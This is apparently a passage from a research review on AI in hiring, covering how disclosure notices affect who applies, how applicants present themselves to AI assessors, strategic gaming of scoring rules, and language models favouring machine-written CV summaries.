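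The survey also suggests that men might have left because they expected more competition with an AI. Women guessed that an employer using human evaluators would have 12 applicants at that stage and one using AI would have 77, while men guessed 9 and 84. As with the recorded interviews, that expectation could put anyone off. If women also expected less discrimination with an AI, they would have had a reason to stay that men mostly lacked. This would fit what both sexes did, but it does not explain why, for women, the expected drop in discrimination would have outweighed so many extra rivals.

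Avery and colleagues also surveyed the applicants who finished. Women reported bias at similar rates whether a human (27%) or an AI (24%) was going to evaluate them. The researchers reason that the women most worried about human bias had already dropped out, which would narrow the gap. That is possible, but the figures are not directly comparable with those from the earlier survey, because this one asked about any bias in the evaluation and the earlier one asked about bias against the respondent's own sex.

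In the same survey, 75% of the men who finished with a human evaluator considered the job important or valuable, compared with 52% of those who finished with an AI. The notice may have lowered the value men placed on the job, *V*. Or it may have driven away the men who valued the job most, perhaps because, as the researchers speculate, some confident men counted on charming a human recruiter. The survey does not show which explanation is right, and men in the general survey rated the job about the same under both evaluators.

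In a further survey of 124 people in fields outside technology, women were 19 points less likely to expect bias from an AI than from a human, while men were 28 points less likely. If expected bias drives applications, an AI notice in those fields might attract men at least as much as women.

Irlenbusch and colleagues tested expected discrimination more directly. They told half of their participants that evaluators would see their gender and the other half that it would stay hidden. If women feared discrimination, hiding their gender should have made them more willing to apply, particularly to a human. It made no detectable difference for either sex with any of the four evaluators. The estimates are loose, however, and a difference of several points in either direction would be compatible with the data. (A statement that an algorithm ignores gender is a different kind of notice, since it describes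 the tool as well as the applicant's file.)

Women in that experiment also did not expect to do relatively better with an AI. Men and women, whether competitive or not, all expected its score to be 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than a human's.

Many of these women misjudged their prospects. Human evaluators gave men and women the same average score, about 6.7, while the AI gave women 6.2 and men 4.8. In the recorded interviews, the AI scored women higher than professional recruiters did. Women in both experiments therefore stood to gain from an AI evaluator, but they could not have learned this from a notice that only names the evaluator.

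### Why do the experiments disagree?

A third comparison comes from Avery and colleagues' experiment on recorded interviews, where the AI notice had much the same effect on both sexes, as described in the previous section. The last column below gives the change in women's rate minus the change in men's, with an approximate 95% confidence interval. A positive number means the AI notice shifted the pool towards women.

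| Experiment | People | Women, human to AI | Men, human to AI | Shift towards women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web developer job, 2021–22 | 726 | 52% to 69% | 60% to 48% | +30 (12 to 49) |
| Recorded interviews, 2024 | 2,466 | 38% to 37% | 43% to 40% | +2 (−6 to 10) |
| Paid application task, planned in November 2024 | 1,191 | 33% to 29% | 33% to 30% | −1 (−6 to 3) |

The first and third experiments appear to conflict partly because the first found a large effect and the third found no clear effect. The second experiment's results agree well with the third's but differ from the first's.

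Sample size probably explains some of the gap. Small experiments give imprecise estimates, which reach statistical significance mainly when they happen to be large, so striking results from small samples tend to shrink when researchers repeat the experiment. The recorded-interview experiment had more than three times as many people and a much larger share of women. Gender was also one of its original questions, and its preregistration, *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment*, mentions that extra screening might put off applicants of one gender more than another.

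But if the true effect were the same in both real hiring experiments, chance would produce estimates this far apart only about one time in 200. So some of the difference is probably real, and several features of the experiments could explain it.

The difference between a real job and a paid task cannot be the main reason the findings differ, because the recorded interviews were for real jobs and the women who applied for them did not favour the AI. It might still help explain why the online participants showed no preference for AI. They had no career at stake and little reason to fear sexism from a stranger marking a text about sums. Irlenbusch and colleagues also point out that a notice from a real employer gives applicants an impression of the firm, and their online task had no firm to judge.

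The share of men in the field is a more plausible explanation. Men made up 76% of applicants for the web developer job. In the later experiment, women were 21% of applicants for the programming job, 41% for web design and 71% for content creation. About half of the women in that experiment had applied to be content creators, where they may have expected little bias from human recruiters. The published comparison of evaluators combines the three jobs, so a preference for AI among the relatively few female programmers might not show up in the average. Breaking down the existing data by job would help settle this.

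Timing could also matter. The web developer experiment finished before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the other two came later. In 2021, applicants may have thought of an AI evaluator as an impartial scoring machine. By 2024, many people had seen a chatbot make mistakes and had more opportunity to read about biased AI. This would fit the pattern, but the experiments cover only two points in time and differ in many other ways, and none of them asked similar applicants the same questions before and after ChatGPT.

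The interview format also changed from typing to speaking. But if fear of human bias had been the main reason for women's preference in 2021, that preference should have been at least as strong when a recruiter would watch them on video. The later experiment found no sign of this, as the AI notice affected the gap between men and women similarly in audio and video interviews.

The first experiment probably overestimated a real preference among some women in a male-dominated field, and that preference may have faded since. The two later experiments are a better guide to an ordinary vacancy today. They make a shift of more than about 10 points in either direction unlikely. A shift of a few points would be hard to detect but could still matter to an employer with many applicants.

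None of the three experiments had a control group that saw no notice. This matters particularly for the web developer job, where the words "our in-person hiring team" may have put some women off by reminding them of past discrimination. If so, part of the 18-point rise could come from that effect, and a disclosure law would not produce that part.

### Race, age and disability

Avery and colleagues also looked at race in the web developer experiment, although they had not planned to or designed the experiment for it. In a footnote, they report that applicants from racial minorities finished more often when they expected an AI and that white applicants finished less often. The effects of race and gender appeared to add up, so completion rose most among minority women and fell most among white men.

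These results suggest that expected discrimination might work similarly for race and gender, but they are weak evidence. The paper gives no figures or tests for them. Only 49 women received the AI notice, so the group of minority women must have been even smaller. An analysis chosen after seeing the data is also more likely to find a chance pattern than one planned in advance.

The larger experiment has not filled this gap. Its recorded interviews put off underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, about as much as white and Asian applicants. But the published comparison does not separate people who expected an AI from those who expected a human. The AI scored the minority applicants about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than the recruiters did, so they too stood to gain from the AI, but it is unknown whether they expected to.

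None of the three papers breaks down application decisions by age or disability. Participants in Irlenbusch and colleagues' study were 44 years old on average and knew that the evaluator would see their age. Older participants might have expected a human or an AI to hold their age against them, but the paper does not compare them with younger ones.

Disabled applicants' reactions may depend on their condition and on the interview. Someone who stammers might prefer software that scores only a written transcript, as the AI in the recorded interviews did, to a recruiter who listens to the recording. Another might worry that the software would transcribe her speech badly. A notice that mentions only "AI" wouldn't give either applicant enough information to judge.

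## Do applicants describe themselves differently to an AI?

Online experiments have repeatedly shown that people who expect an AI to assess them describe themselves as slightly more analytical and slightly less intuitive than people who expect a human. It is much less certain that this shift changes who gets hired or favours one group over another.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) provides most of the evidence, from 12 studies with 13,342 people. In every study, participants who expected an AI to assess them put more weight on reasoning things through, and less on going by feeling, than those who expected a person to assess them.

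### Why would people stress analysis?

Applicants who get only an evaluator notice have to guess what will score well, so they rely on what they already believe about machines. Earlier research found that people see AI as good at logic and poor at emotion and intuition. Goergen and colleagues propose that people therefore assume an AI will reward logic in the people it evaluates.

In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictional college. The researchers told half of them that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half that a person would, without saying what the task was. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7.

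The average analytical score was 6.00 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one. The average intuitive score was lower with the AI, at 4.20 compared with 4.82. The analytical gap is about as large as if two in five people had raised all their answers by one point.

Participants also rated how strongly the assessor would favour analytical qualities over intuitive ones. Here the gap was much larger, with ratings of 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Participants who expected a stronger preference for analytical qualities also described themselves as more analytical. In the study's statistical model, this expectation accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in how analytical participants said they were.

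But that model relies on a correlation. Participants reported their beliefs in the same survey as their self-descriptions, and some may have adjusted one to fit the other. Better evidence comes from two later experiments, in which the shift disappeared or reversed after people wrote down reasons to doubt the belief.

None of the studies tested whether real hiring software rewards analytical answers. If it does not, applicants who shift toward such answers could hurt their chances. For example, an applicant who leaves out her story about calming an angry customer would lose marks with a tool that scores empathy.

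### A real job on Upwork

The researchers first looked for the effect among real applicants. They advertised for an event planner on the freelancing site Upwork, using two job posts that differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess applications. They invited each of 1,861 freelancers to one of the two posts, and 354 applied. After exclusions, 278 applications remained.

On the application form, freelancers rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 for the AI post and 4.02 for the human one (p = 0.04). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about half a standard deviation.

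Only people who applied gave a rating, so this gap could reflect a difference in who applied. Suppose the AI post drew the same people a human's post would have, except that a fifth of them, all of whom would have rated themselves 3, were replaced by people who rated themselves 5. The average would rise by 0.4 points without anyone changing their self-description. The two posts drew similar numbers of usable applications (148 for the AI and 130 for the human), but the mix of people could still differ.

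Two other features make the pilot hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that they alternated batches of invitations between the posts instead of assigning freelancers at random. They also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the AI tool or the recruiter, which prompts people to be strategic in a way that an ordinary disclosure notice does not.

### The same people, with no choice about applying

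In the online experiments, disclosure had little effect on who took part, because the researchers recruited people before telling them whether an AI would assess them, and few left afterwards. Any difference in their answers therefore comes from how they presented themselves.

Study 4 is the most realistic of these. Its 1,789 participants competed for places in a pool of people who would be invited to future research studies, and their answers determined who got in. The researchers told one group that a "qualified algorithm" would assess them and the other that a "qualified person" would. Only 14 people in each group dropped out.

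Participants ranked eight qualities from most to least descriptive of themselves. Four were analytical and four intuitive, and earlier testing had shown that people found the two sets about equally flattering. Moving one quality up the ranking pushed another down. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four, and 18 if the two sets are evenly balanced.

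The median was 18 for people who expected a person and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. This difference is equivalent to moving one analytical quality up past two intuitive ones. Its size did not depend on how analytical people thought a member of the research pool needed to be, which suggests that they were responding more to the assessor than to the role.

The table compares the studies. The last column gives the approximate chance that a randomly chosen person who expected an AI assessor gave a more analytical answer than a randomly chosen person from the other group. The chance would be 50% if the assessor made no difference.

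| Study | People | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor | Chance that the "AI" person is more analytical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork pilot | 278 | Self-rating, 1 to 7 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 57% |
| Study 1 | 513 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 62% |
| Study 2 | 1,166 | Thinking (1) or feeling (7) | 2.54 | 3.00 | 58% |
| Study 3, first round | 1,138, a third with no assessor | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 5.85 | 5.60 | 57% |
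| Study 4 | 1,789 | Rank total, 10 (analytical) to 26 | 16 | 18 | 56% |

The effect is consistent but small. A reader could hardly tell from a single self-description which assessor its writer had in mind. Four further replications by the same team, with 1,424 people in total, found effects ranging from slightly smaller than the pilot's to much larger than Study 1's.

### How do people describe themselves when nobody is judging?

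Study 3 added a group who described how they approach tasks, with no mention of any assessment. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting a human assessor therefore raised scores by about 0.2 points, and expecting an AI raised them by a further 0.25.

Goergen and colleagues treat the unassessed answers as an approximation of the truth. Those answers are probably more candid, but they are still self-descriptions, and people can flatter themselves in an anonymous survey. The experiment shows that an AI assessor moves people further from their unassessed answers, but it can't establish that those answers are better evidence of how someone thinks.

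The unassessed group also can't stand in for job applicants who hear nothing about AI, because those applicants still know that someone or something will judge them. Their scores would probably fall between 5.60 (human assessor) and 5.85 (AI assessor), depending on how likely they think an AI assessor is. If they put the chance at 60% and their answers shift in proportion, a notice would raise their scores by only 0.1 points. The 60% figure may be realistic, since real applicants the researchers surveyed already suspected an algorithm, although the company had not mentioned one.

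### Would 27% be selected only under AI assessment?

At least four days after the first round of Study 3, participants described themselves again to a randomly assigned assessor, either an AI or a human. The 390 people who switched from one kind of assessor to the other averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human.

The researchers then imagined an employer that selects everyone whose analytical score is above 6. They report that 27% of participants would be selected if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. They found similar patterns at other thresholds.

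*Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (Petrova, 2026) reports the figure as a share of the people who pass with an AI, but it is a share of all participants. So if about half of participants pass with an AI, more than half of those who pass would fail with a human.

Even with the right denominator, the 27% is easy to misread. It counts the people who pass only with an AI, but there must also be people who pass only with a human, and the article does not give their share. People also give different answers on different days, so some would cross the threshold between two rounds with the same assessor. The article does not report how many, only that people moved further when the assessor changed and that this change explained at most 3% of the variation in how far they moved.

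The published averages and test results allow a rough reconstruction. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true of a scale that stops at 7.

| Assessors in the two rounds | Pass both rounds | Pass only one round |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, one human | 19% | 31% with the AI only, 12% with the human only |
| Human both times | 15% | 16% in the first only, 16% in the second only |
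| AI both times | 32% | 18% in the first only, 18% in the second only |

The reconstruction's 31% is close enough to the published 27% for its other figures to be informative. Judging by those figures, more than half of the 27% could come from ordinary inconsistency. The net change is a better measure of the AI assessor's effect. About 50% of people pass with an AI and 31% with a human, so roughly 19 more people in every 100 pass with an AI.

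Even that gain depends on a fixed pass mark. An employer with ten vacancies cannot hire everyone who newly passes, and would have to raise the mark. All its applicants would also have read the same notice. The employer would hire a different ten people only if some applicants became more analytical by a larger amount than others, because an equal shift would leave their ranking the same.

The calculation is also based on selection by self-description alone. Most employers would combine it with a CV, a test or an interview, which would reduce its influence. No AI scored these answers, so the figure reflects only the effect of expecting to be assessed by an AI.

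### Does it happen in interviews and paid work?

Almost all of this evidence comes from online participants who described themselves on one dimension, from analytical to intuitive. In Study 3, participants were also asked about other qualities, and those who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks, less attentive to ethical and social considerations, and less inclined to make an effort. The researchers present these results as exploratory.

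Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, measured what people did rather than how they described themselves. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. Half expected ChatGPT to grade the captions, and the other half expected a graduate student. Everyone knew the grader would look for interesting, effortful and accurate captions, and each caption ranked in the top 30% earned a dollar.

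People writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions than people writing for a human, averaging 251 characters compared with 229. They also spent less time on each caption, but only because they pasted in text more often. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption out of 9. ChatGPT gave higher marks to the captions written for a human (6.32 compared with 6.05), while the students slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT (5.07 compared with 4.97).

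People wrote different amounts for a human assessor than for ChatGPT, and this is firmer evidence that the assessor changed behaviour than the difference in caption quality. Almog and colleagues conclude that people do worse work for an AI, because both kinds of grader preferred the captions written for a human when length was equal. But comparing captions of equal length could partly compare different kinds of people, since someone who writes 250 characters may be unusually keen if writing for a human but average if writing for ChatGPT.

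The researchers suspect that participants kept their captions short because they thought a human would prefer concise writing. But the students gave about one extra point for every 100 characters, while ChatGPT gave half a point. If the researchers are right, people can misjudge a human assessor as easily as an AI.

Results from recorded interviews are less consistent. Suen and Hung (2024), in *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, tested three versions of an AI interview platform on real applicants and asked them how they had tried to make a good impression. Some versions increased honest self-promotion or deception, and others reduced it. The interview's design may therefore matter as much as the presence of AI.

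Applicants on video may also emphasize qualities other than analytical ones. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) draws on accounts from interviewees and Reddit users, dozens of whom described deliberately using keywords for an AI interviewer. One person also "smiled like a maniac". These accounts cannot show how common this is, or whether the same people would have smiled less at a recruiter. But they suggest that someone on camera may think an AI rewards cheerfulness, which the analytical scale would not measure.

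Answering differently may not change applicants' scores much. In the web developer experiment from the previous section, applicants who finished the typed interview got similar AI scores whether they had expected an AI or a human. But the two notices led different people to stay in the process, so the similar scores may partly reflect who stayed rather than how they answered.

Goergen and colleagues make larger claims when they write for employers. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025), they warn that companies using AI may be "screening out exactly the candidates they need" and suggest that applicants may become more alike. De Bellis is blunter in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), describing people who become "analytical, rule-compliant, predictable".

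None of the experiments followed anyone into a job, so they cannot show whether the descriptions people give an AI predict performance less well than those they give a human. The main results are differences between averages, which cannot show whether people's scores became more alike. If everyone moves half a point in the same direction, the average changes but people differ from one another as much as before. Scores could bunch together near the top of the scale, but testing for that would require comparing the spread of answers.

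### Do some groups shift more than others?

If two groups have similar scores and shift by the same amount, their pass rates stay similar. A group gains or loses mainly when it shifts by more or less than others. (With a fixed pass mark, an equal shift can also alter the impact ratio somewhat if the groups' scores were different to begin with.)

Study 2 is the best test of whether applicants describe themselves differently to an AI. The researchers recruited a sample of Americans that matched the national population in age, gender and ethnicity, and measured their personalities, circumstances and attitudes to AI. Four days later, 1,166 of them returned and described how they would approach tasks in a job, knowing that either an AI or a human would assess them. The average shift was 0.46 points on a 7-point scale.

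Age was the only characteristic tested that made a statistically significant difference to how much people shifted (p = 0.03). Younger people shifted more, and the effect was no longer statistically detectable after age 62. The published estimate implies a shift of roughly 0.7 points for a 25-year-old and 0.3 for a 65-year-old.

A difference of that size could push an employer's impact ratio below the four-fifths (0.8) line. Suppose the employer selected on this scale alone, with a pass mark that 30% of each age group would reach if they expected a human. If they expected an AI, about 47% of the 25-year-olds and 37% of the 65-year-olds would reach the same mark, and the impact ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.79.

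But the age result is weak. The researchers tested at least 17 characteristics. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, chance would still produce at least one result this strong about 40% of the time. The researchers had planned their sample size around a stricter 1% significance threshold to allow for tests of this kind, and the age result does not meet it. Agreeableness and fear of negative evaluation came close to significance, and there were signs that unemployed people shifted more than employed people and retired people less. These possible effects need further research before they can be treated as findings.

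The researchers measured how much people knew about AI, how they felt about it and how often they used it. None of these significantly predicted how much their self-descriptions shifted, so familiarity with AI may not be enough to change what people think it rewards.

Gender made no significant difference either, but the test could easily have missed one. With 1,166 people, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between men's and women's shifts only if it was at least about 0.5 points, which is more than the average shift. Men could have shifted by 0.6 points and women by 0.3 without the test detecting the difference. The article does not list race or disability among the characteristics tested.

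The researchers have published their data, so a better test is possible without a new experiment. Four of their studies used the ranking task from Study 4 and together included about 6,700 people who expected either only an AI or only a human to assess them. Pooling these studies could detect a difference between men and women less than half as large as the smallest one Study 2 could detect.

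## Does disclosure help people game the evaluation?

Explaining what an AI looks for seems to make applicants more honest. In the best experiments so far, people embellished more when they learned only that an AI would evaluate them, but this increase largely disappeared when they also read a general description of its criteria. But mathematical models suggest that applicants who knew the exact scoring rule could exploit it, and that the employer's countermeasures could shut out qualified people. Applicants can also game some evaluations without any disclosure by having a language model write their CV, because language models tend to choose CVs that language models have written.

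### When is a higher score gaming?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Children from homes with many books tend to succeed, so the school could use the number of books to decide whom to admit. If parents found out, they could fill the attic with books nobody reads, which would raise their child's score without making her a better pupil. They could also read the books with her, which might make her a better pupil, and her higher score would then be accurate.

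The researchers limit the word "gaming" to methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. An applicant who invents a past job is not gaming by this definition, although she also raises her score without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

An evaluator notice leaves her guessing what will score well, so a criteria notice looks like the more dangerous of the two.

### How an employer and its applicants respond to each other

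Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a sequence of moves, which they call strategic classification:

1. The employer publishes a rule for accepting people.
2. Each applicant works out what it would cost to change her information enough to pass, and does so if passing is worth more than that.
3. The employer anticipates this when it chooses the rule, and picks the one that gets the most decisions right.

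An applicant whose true information is *x* chooses what to show, *y*, to maximise *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*), where *f*(*y*) is the value to her of the resulting decision and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of showing *y* instead of *x*. The employer counts a decision as accurate if it was right for *x*.

Suppose applicants get whole-number scores and are qualified if their true score is at least 70. Passing is worth 10 units, and each extra point costs 1 unit for members of group A and 2 units for members of group B, perhaps because group A can more easily afford coaching. If applicants are willing to break even, members of A can add up to 10 points and members of B up to 5.

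| Pass mark | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | A with 60–69, B with 65–69 | None |
| 75 | A with 65–69 | None |
| 80 | None | B with 70–74 |

If everyone belonged to group A, the employer could set the mark at 80, which every qualified person could reach and nobody else could. But qualified members of group B with true scores from 70 to 74 would fail at that mark. An employer usually can't set a different mark for each group, and lowering the shared mark from 80 toward 75 wrongly fails fewer members of B but wrongly passes more members of A. At 77, for example, members of B with true scores of 70 or 71 still wrongly fail, and members of A with 67 to 69 wrongly pass.

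*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) reaches a similar result in a more general model. When one group faces higher costs, the employer's best single rule wrongly admits some of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some of the disadvantaged group, even if the employer knows everyone's costs.

### Qualified people pay too

A stricter mark also makes some qualified people spend more to be accepted. At a mark of 80, someone in group A with a true score of 75 spends 5, and someone with the same score in group B spends 10. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) use "social burden" for the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. If qualified people's true scores were spread evenly from 70 to 99 in both groups, the burden would be zero for both at a mark of 70. It would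 be 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B at a mark of 75, and 1.8 for A and 3.7 for B at a mark of 80.

Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an employer that guards against gaming to make its decisions more accurate also increases this burden. They show that the gap in burden between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group can widen as accuracy improves, and they use American credit scores to illustrate the problem.

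Hu and colleagues found that subsidising the disadvantaged group can backfire. Suppose the employer in the example mostly wants to avoid losing qualified people, so it sets the mark at 75. If it then pays for coaching that cuts group B's cost to 1 per point, it can raise the mark to 80 and make no errors. A member of B with a true score of 73 used to spend 4 to reach 75, and now spends 7 to reach 80. Nobody in either group is better off and many are worse off. Only the employer gains, provided its better decisions are worth the price of the coaching.

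These models assume that people always do what benefits them most, given the money and effort it takes, which Milli and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. The example also assumes that coaching raises scores without improving the skill being tested. If coaching did improve that skill, some people who started below 70 would become qualified, and an employer would be wrong to raise the mark to keep them out.

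An employer also can't count on finding the best defence. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where costs have a simple structure, such as the price of extra books, but prove that no efficient method exists for the general problem under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve them.

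### Does secrecy prevent gaming?

An employer may prefer to keep a rule secret if applicants could exploit it. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. In Germany, for example, a volunteer project collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can do harm even when people guess the rule almost correctly. The researchers consider a firm that designs a rule to withstand gaming by people who know it, then keeps the rule secret.

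In the example, suppose the pass mark is 80 but group A believes it is 78. Members with true scores from 70 to 77 game the evaluation just enough to reach 78, while those with 78 or 79 do nothing because they think they have already passed. They all fail, although they are qualified and would have passed if they had known the mark. A two-point mistake therefore leads to wrong decisions across a ten-point range of true scores, because gaming bunches people at the mark they believe in.

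Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the error rate under a secret rule minus the error rate under the same rule made public. This difference can be negative, since unqualified people can also guess the rule wrong and fail. But in their experiments, which included a large set of real loan requests, it could be quite large. Secrecy could also disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who have fewer friends' results to learn from.

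Similarly, *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* shows that a firm benefits from revealing its algorithm under a broad set of conditions, even when users are strategic. Legal notices usually fall between secrecy and full disclosure. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models such partial disclosure and proves that finding the most useful version is also intractable in general. Experiments are therefore needed to learn how people respond to a typical notice.

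### Embellishment with and without an explanation

Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of notice in *From Opacity to Transparency*. In their first experiment, 466 people recorded answers to two interview questions for an imaginary management job, with a bonus for doing well. One group read that a person would evaluate the recording, and another read that an AI would. A third group read that an AI would evaluate it, along with an explanation of the AI. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, the explanation listed the AI's inputs (facial expressions, the sentiment of the person's words and specific keywords) and the qualities it would rate (teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality).

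Afterwards, participants reported how much they had embellished by telling fictional stories, inventing accomplishments or borrowing other people's experiences. On a scale from 1 to 7, embellishment was 0.45 points higher with the unexplained AI than with a human evaluator (standard error 0.12). When the AI was explained, embellishment was about the same as with a human. Honest self-promotion fell by 0.45 points with the unexplained AI and recovered with the explanation.

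The stakes were low, so the researchers tripled the bonus from $4 to $12 for 291 new participants, all of whom expected an AI. Average embellishment was 1.86 without the explanation and 1.48 with it, similar to the original results.

The next study used a more realistic setting. People on Prolific wrote a short text for $3 and could apply for a second writing job, which paid $50 for two hours' work and had 100 places. Each of the 398 applicants received one of four notices before recording an interview. The notices described the evaluator as either a human or an AI, with or without an explanation of the criteria.

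When the criteria were not explained, participants again reported embellishing more with an AI evaluator than with a human one, by 0.42 points. Explaining the AI's criteria lowered reported embellishment by 0.33 points, while explaining the human's made almost no difference. The difference between these two effects is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04, calculated from the published standard errors).

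People may underreport their own lies, so the researchers also recruited 398 evaluators. Each read one applicant's writing sample, watched that applicant's interview and judged how much the applicant had embellished. Their ratings followed the same pattern, as the table shows. A dash marks a group that was not in the first experiment.

| Measure | Human | Human, explained | AI | AI, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
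| Self-reported embellishment, first experiment (1 to 7) | about 1.6 | – | about 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Embellishment seen by evaluators, paid-job experiment (1 to 7) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| AI "affinity" score, first experiment (out of 100) | 56.8 | – | 61.4 | 56.8 |

Lakhiwal told the university that applicants facing an unexplained AI "seemed to be throwing the kitchen sink at the situation". On this account, people embellish because they do not know what the evaluator wants, so they embellish less when the AI is explained. But applicants who are told that an AI analyses faces might also hold back because they think it is better at catching liars, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

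Comparing the two AI groups is more useful for lawmakers, because the stated evaluator stays the same and only the amount applicants learn about it changes. This comparison suggests that applicants invent less when a notice gives the criteria than when a bare notice tells them only that an AI will evaluate them. Comparing the AI and human evaluators probably overstates the effect of a bare notice, because these experiments also had no group that was told nothing.

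### Did the explanation help anyone score better?

The interview platform's AI gave applicants who received the explanation an average "affinity" score 4.6 points lower than the group that received no explanation (p < 0.05), and almost the same as the average for the group that expected a human. If applicants had used the explanation to game the software, their scores should have gone up.

The software calculated this score from facial expressions, and the vendor says it measures traits such as trustworthiness and cooperation. So the group that reported inventing the most got the highest average score for these traits. This does not show that individual liars scored higher, but Lakhiwal and colleagues report that the AI's scores did not distinguish honest from deceptive behaviour.

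These results are good evidence that explaining the criteria doesn't encourage lying, but weaker evidence about more targeted gaming. Applicants learned that facial expressions counted, but not which expressions scored well. Someone who packed a true story with likely keywords would also not have reported this as deception. Another 160 people received a more detailed explanation, which said the software would rank them on communication skills, body language and personality. They also embellished less than people given no explanation of the AI, but they still weren't told how to earn points.

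Participants also had little time to prepare. New York City's notice period would give applicants time to ask people who had already taken the same interview, so the experiments cannot rule out gaming that develops as applicants share what worked.

Whether embellishment helps a candidate also depends on whether human evaluators see the AI's scores. In a second experiment, 932 evaluators judged the original interviews, and half of them also saw these scores. Evaluators who didn't see the scores gave lower ratings to people who had faced the unexplained AI, while those who did anchored on the scores and discounted their own judgement. Recruiters who work with AI scores may therefore miss some exaggeration they would otherwise notice.

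### Do people fake more to an AI in other studies?

Two further studies suggest that AI interviews encourage faking. In *人工智能面试对候选人欺骗性印象管理的影响研究* (a study of AI interviews and candidates' deception), Yang, Zhang and Xie asked 200 people to respond to an interview scenario. Those in the AI version showed stronger deceptive tendencies, which the researchers attribute partly to feeling less guilt. *Do job candidates fake to AI?* found that an AI interviewer increased people's intention to fake. But intentions in a scenario may differ from what people do when an employer could check their story.

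By contrast, a field study by Suen and Hung (2025), *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews*, found that interviewees did less extensive embellishing when an AI assisted the assessment, in both live and recorded interviews. The study compared interviews with and without AI assistance across 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers.

Suen also worked on the experiments with Lakhiwal, so the disagreement is not simply between rival research teams. The results may differ because the AI in the field study assisted a human assessor, whom interviewees may have found easier to understand or harder to fool. The groups were also small, with about 36 pairs each if equally sized. Interview design may matter too, as it did in Suen and Hung's earlier experiment, *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*.

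Other software may be able to spot the embellishment that the commercial software missed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant Is Selling and/or Lying*, Suen, Hung and colleagues trained models to use applicants' faces and head movements to identify the tactics they reported using. The models were much more accurate than human interviewers. An employer could use such a model to penalise faking, but applicants who learned about it would have a reason to rehearse their expressions as well as their answers.

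### Language models choose machine-written CVs

Applicants can also gain an advantage without inventing anything. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written CVs from before language models were widely used. They had several models write a new opening summary for each CV from the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. Both described the same person, so any consistent preference had to come from the writing.

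The five larger open and commercial models with the strongest effects showed a "self-preference bias" of 67% to 82% after adjustment for measurable features of the text, such as length and tone. This bias is the probability that a model chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the human one. A bias of 82% means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time, and a bias of 67% means about 84%. Some smaller models showed much weaker effects.

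Better writing could explain part of this, because the adjustment may miss some of what makes a summary good. So the researchers asked 18 people to compare summaries for three of the models. Even when these readers thought the human summary was better, the models consistently chose their own.

There is much weaker evidence that an applicant must use the same model as the employer, as the term "self-preference" suggests. When models compared their own summaries with a rival's, the results varied, and GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Where human readers judged the quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant bias towards itself over another model. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using any capable language model.

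To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool contained a human-written and a machine-written version of five people's CVs, and the model picked four of the ten CVs. The machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in business fields such as sales and accounting.

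The size of this advantage in real hiring is uncertain. In the main comparisons, the models received only the summaries and no job description, so qualifications could not outweigh style. Newer models have since replaced them. The advantage also depends on some applicants not using a language model, because applicants who all use one cannot all get ahead of each other.

Employers can reduce the bias themselves. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B. Taking a majority vote between the model and two small models that had little bias lowered it to between 23% and 30%.

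### Would a notice widen the advantage?

Nobody in this study was responding to a disclosure notice. The advantage exists whenever a language model screens CVs and some applicants use one to write theirs, even if they only wanted to fix their grammar. A notice adds to this advantage only if it changes who uses the tools.

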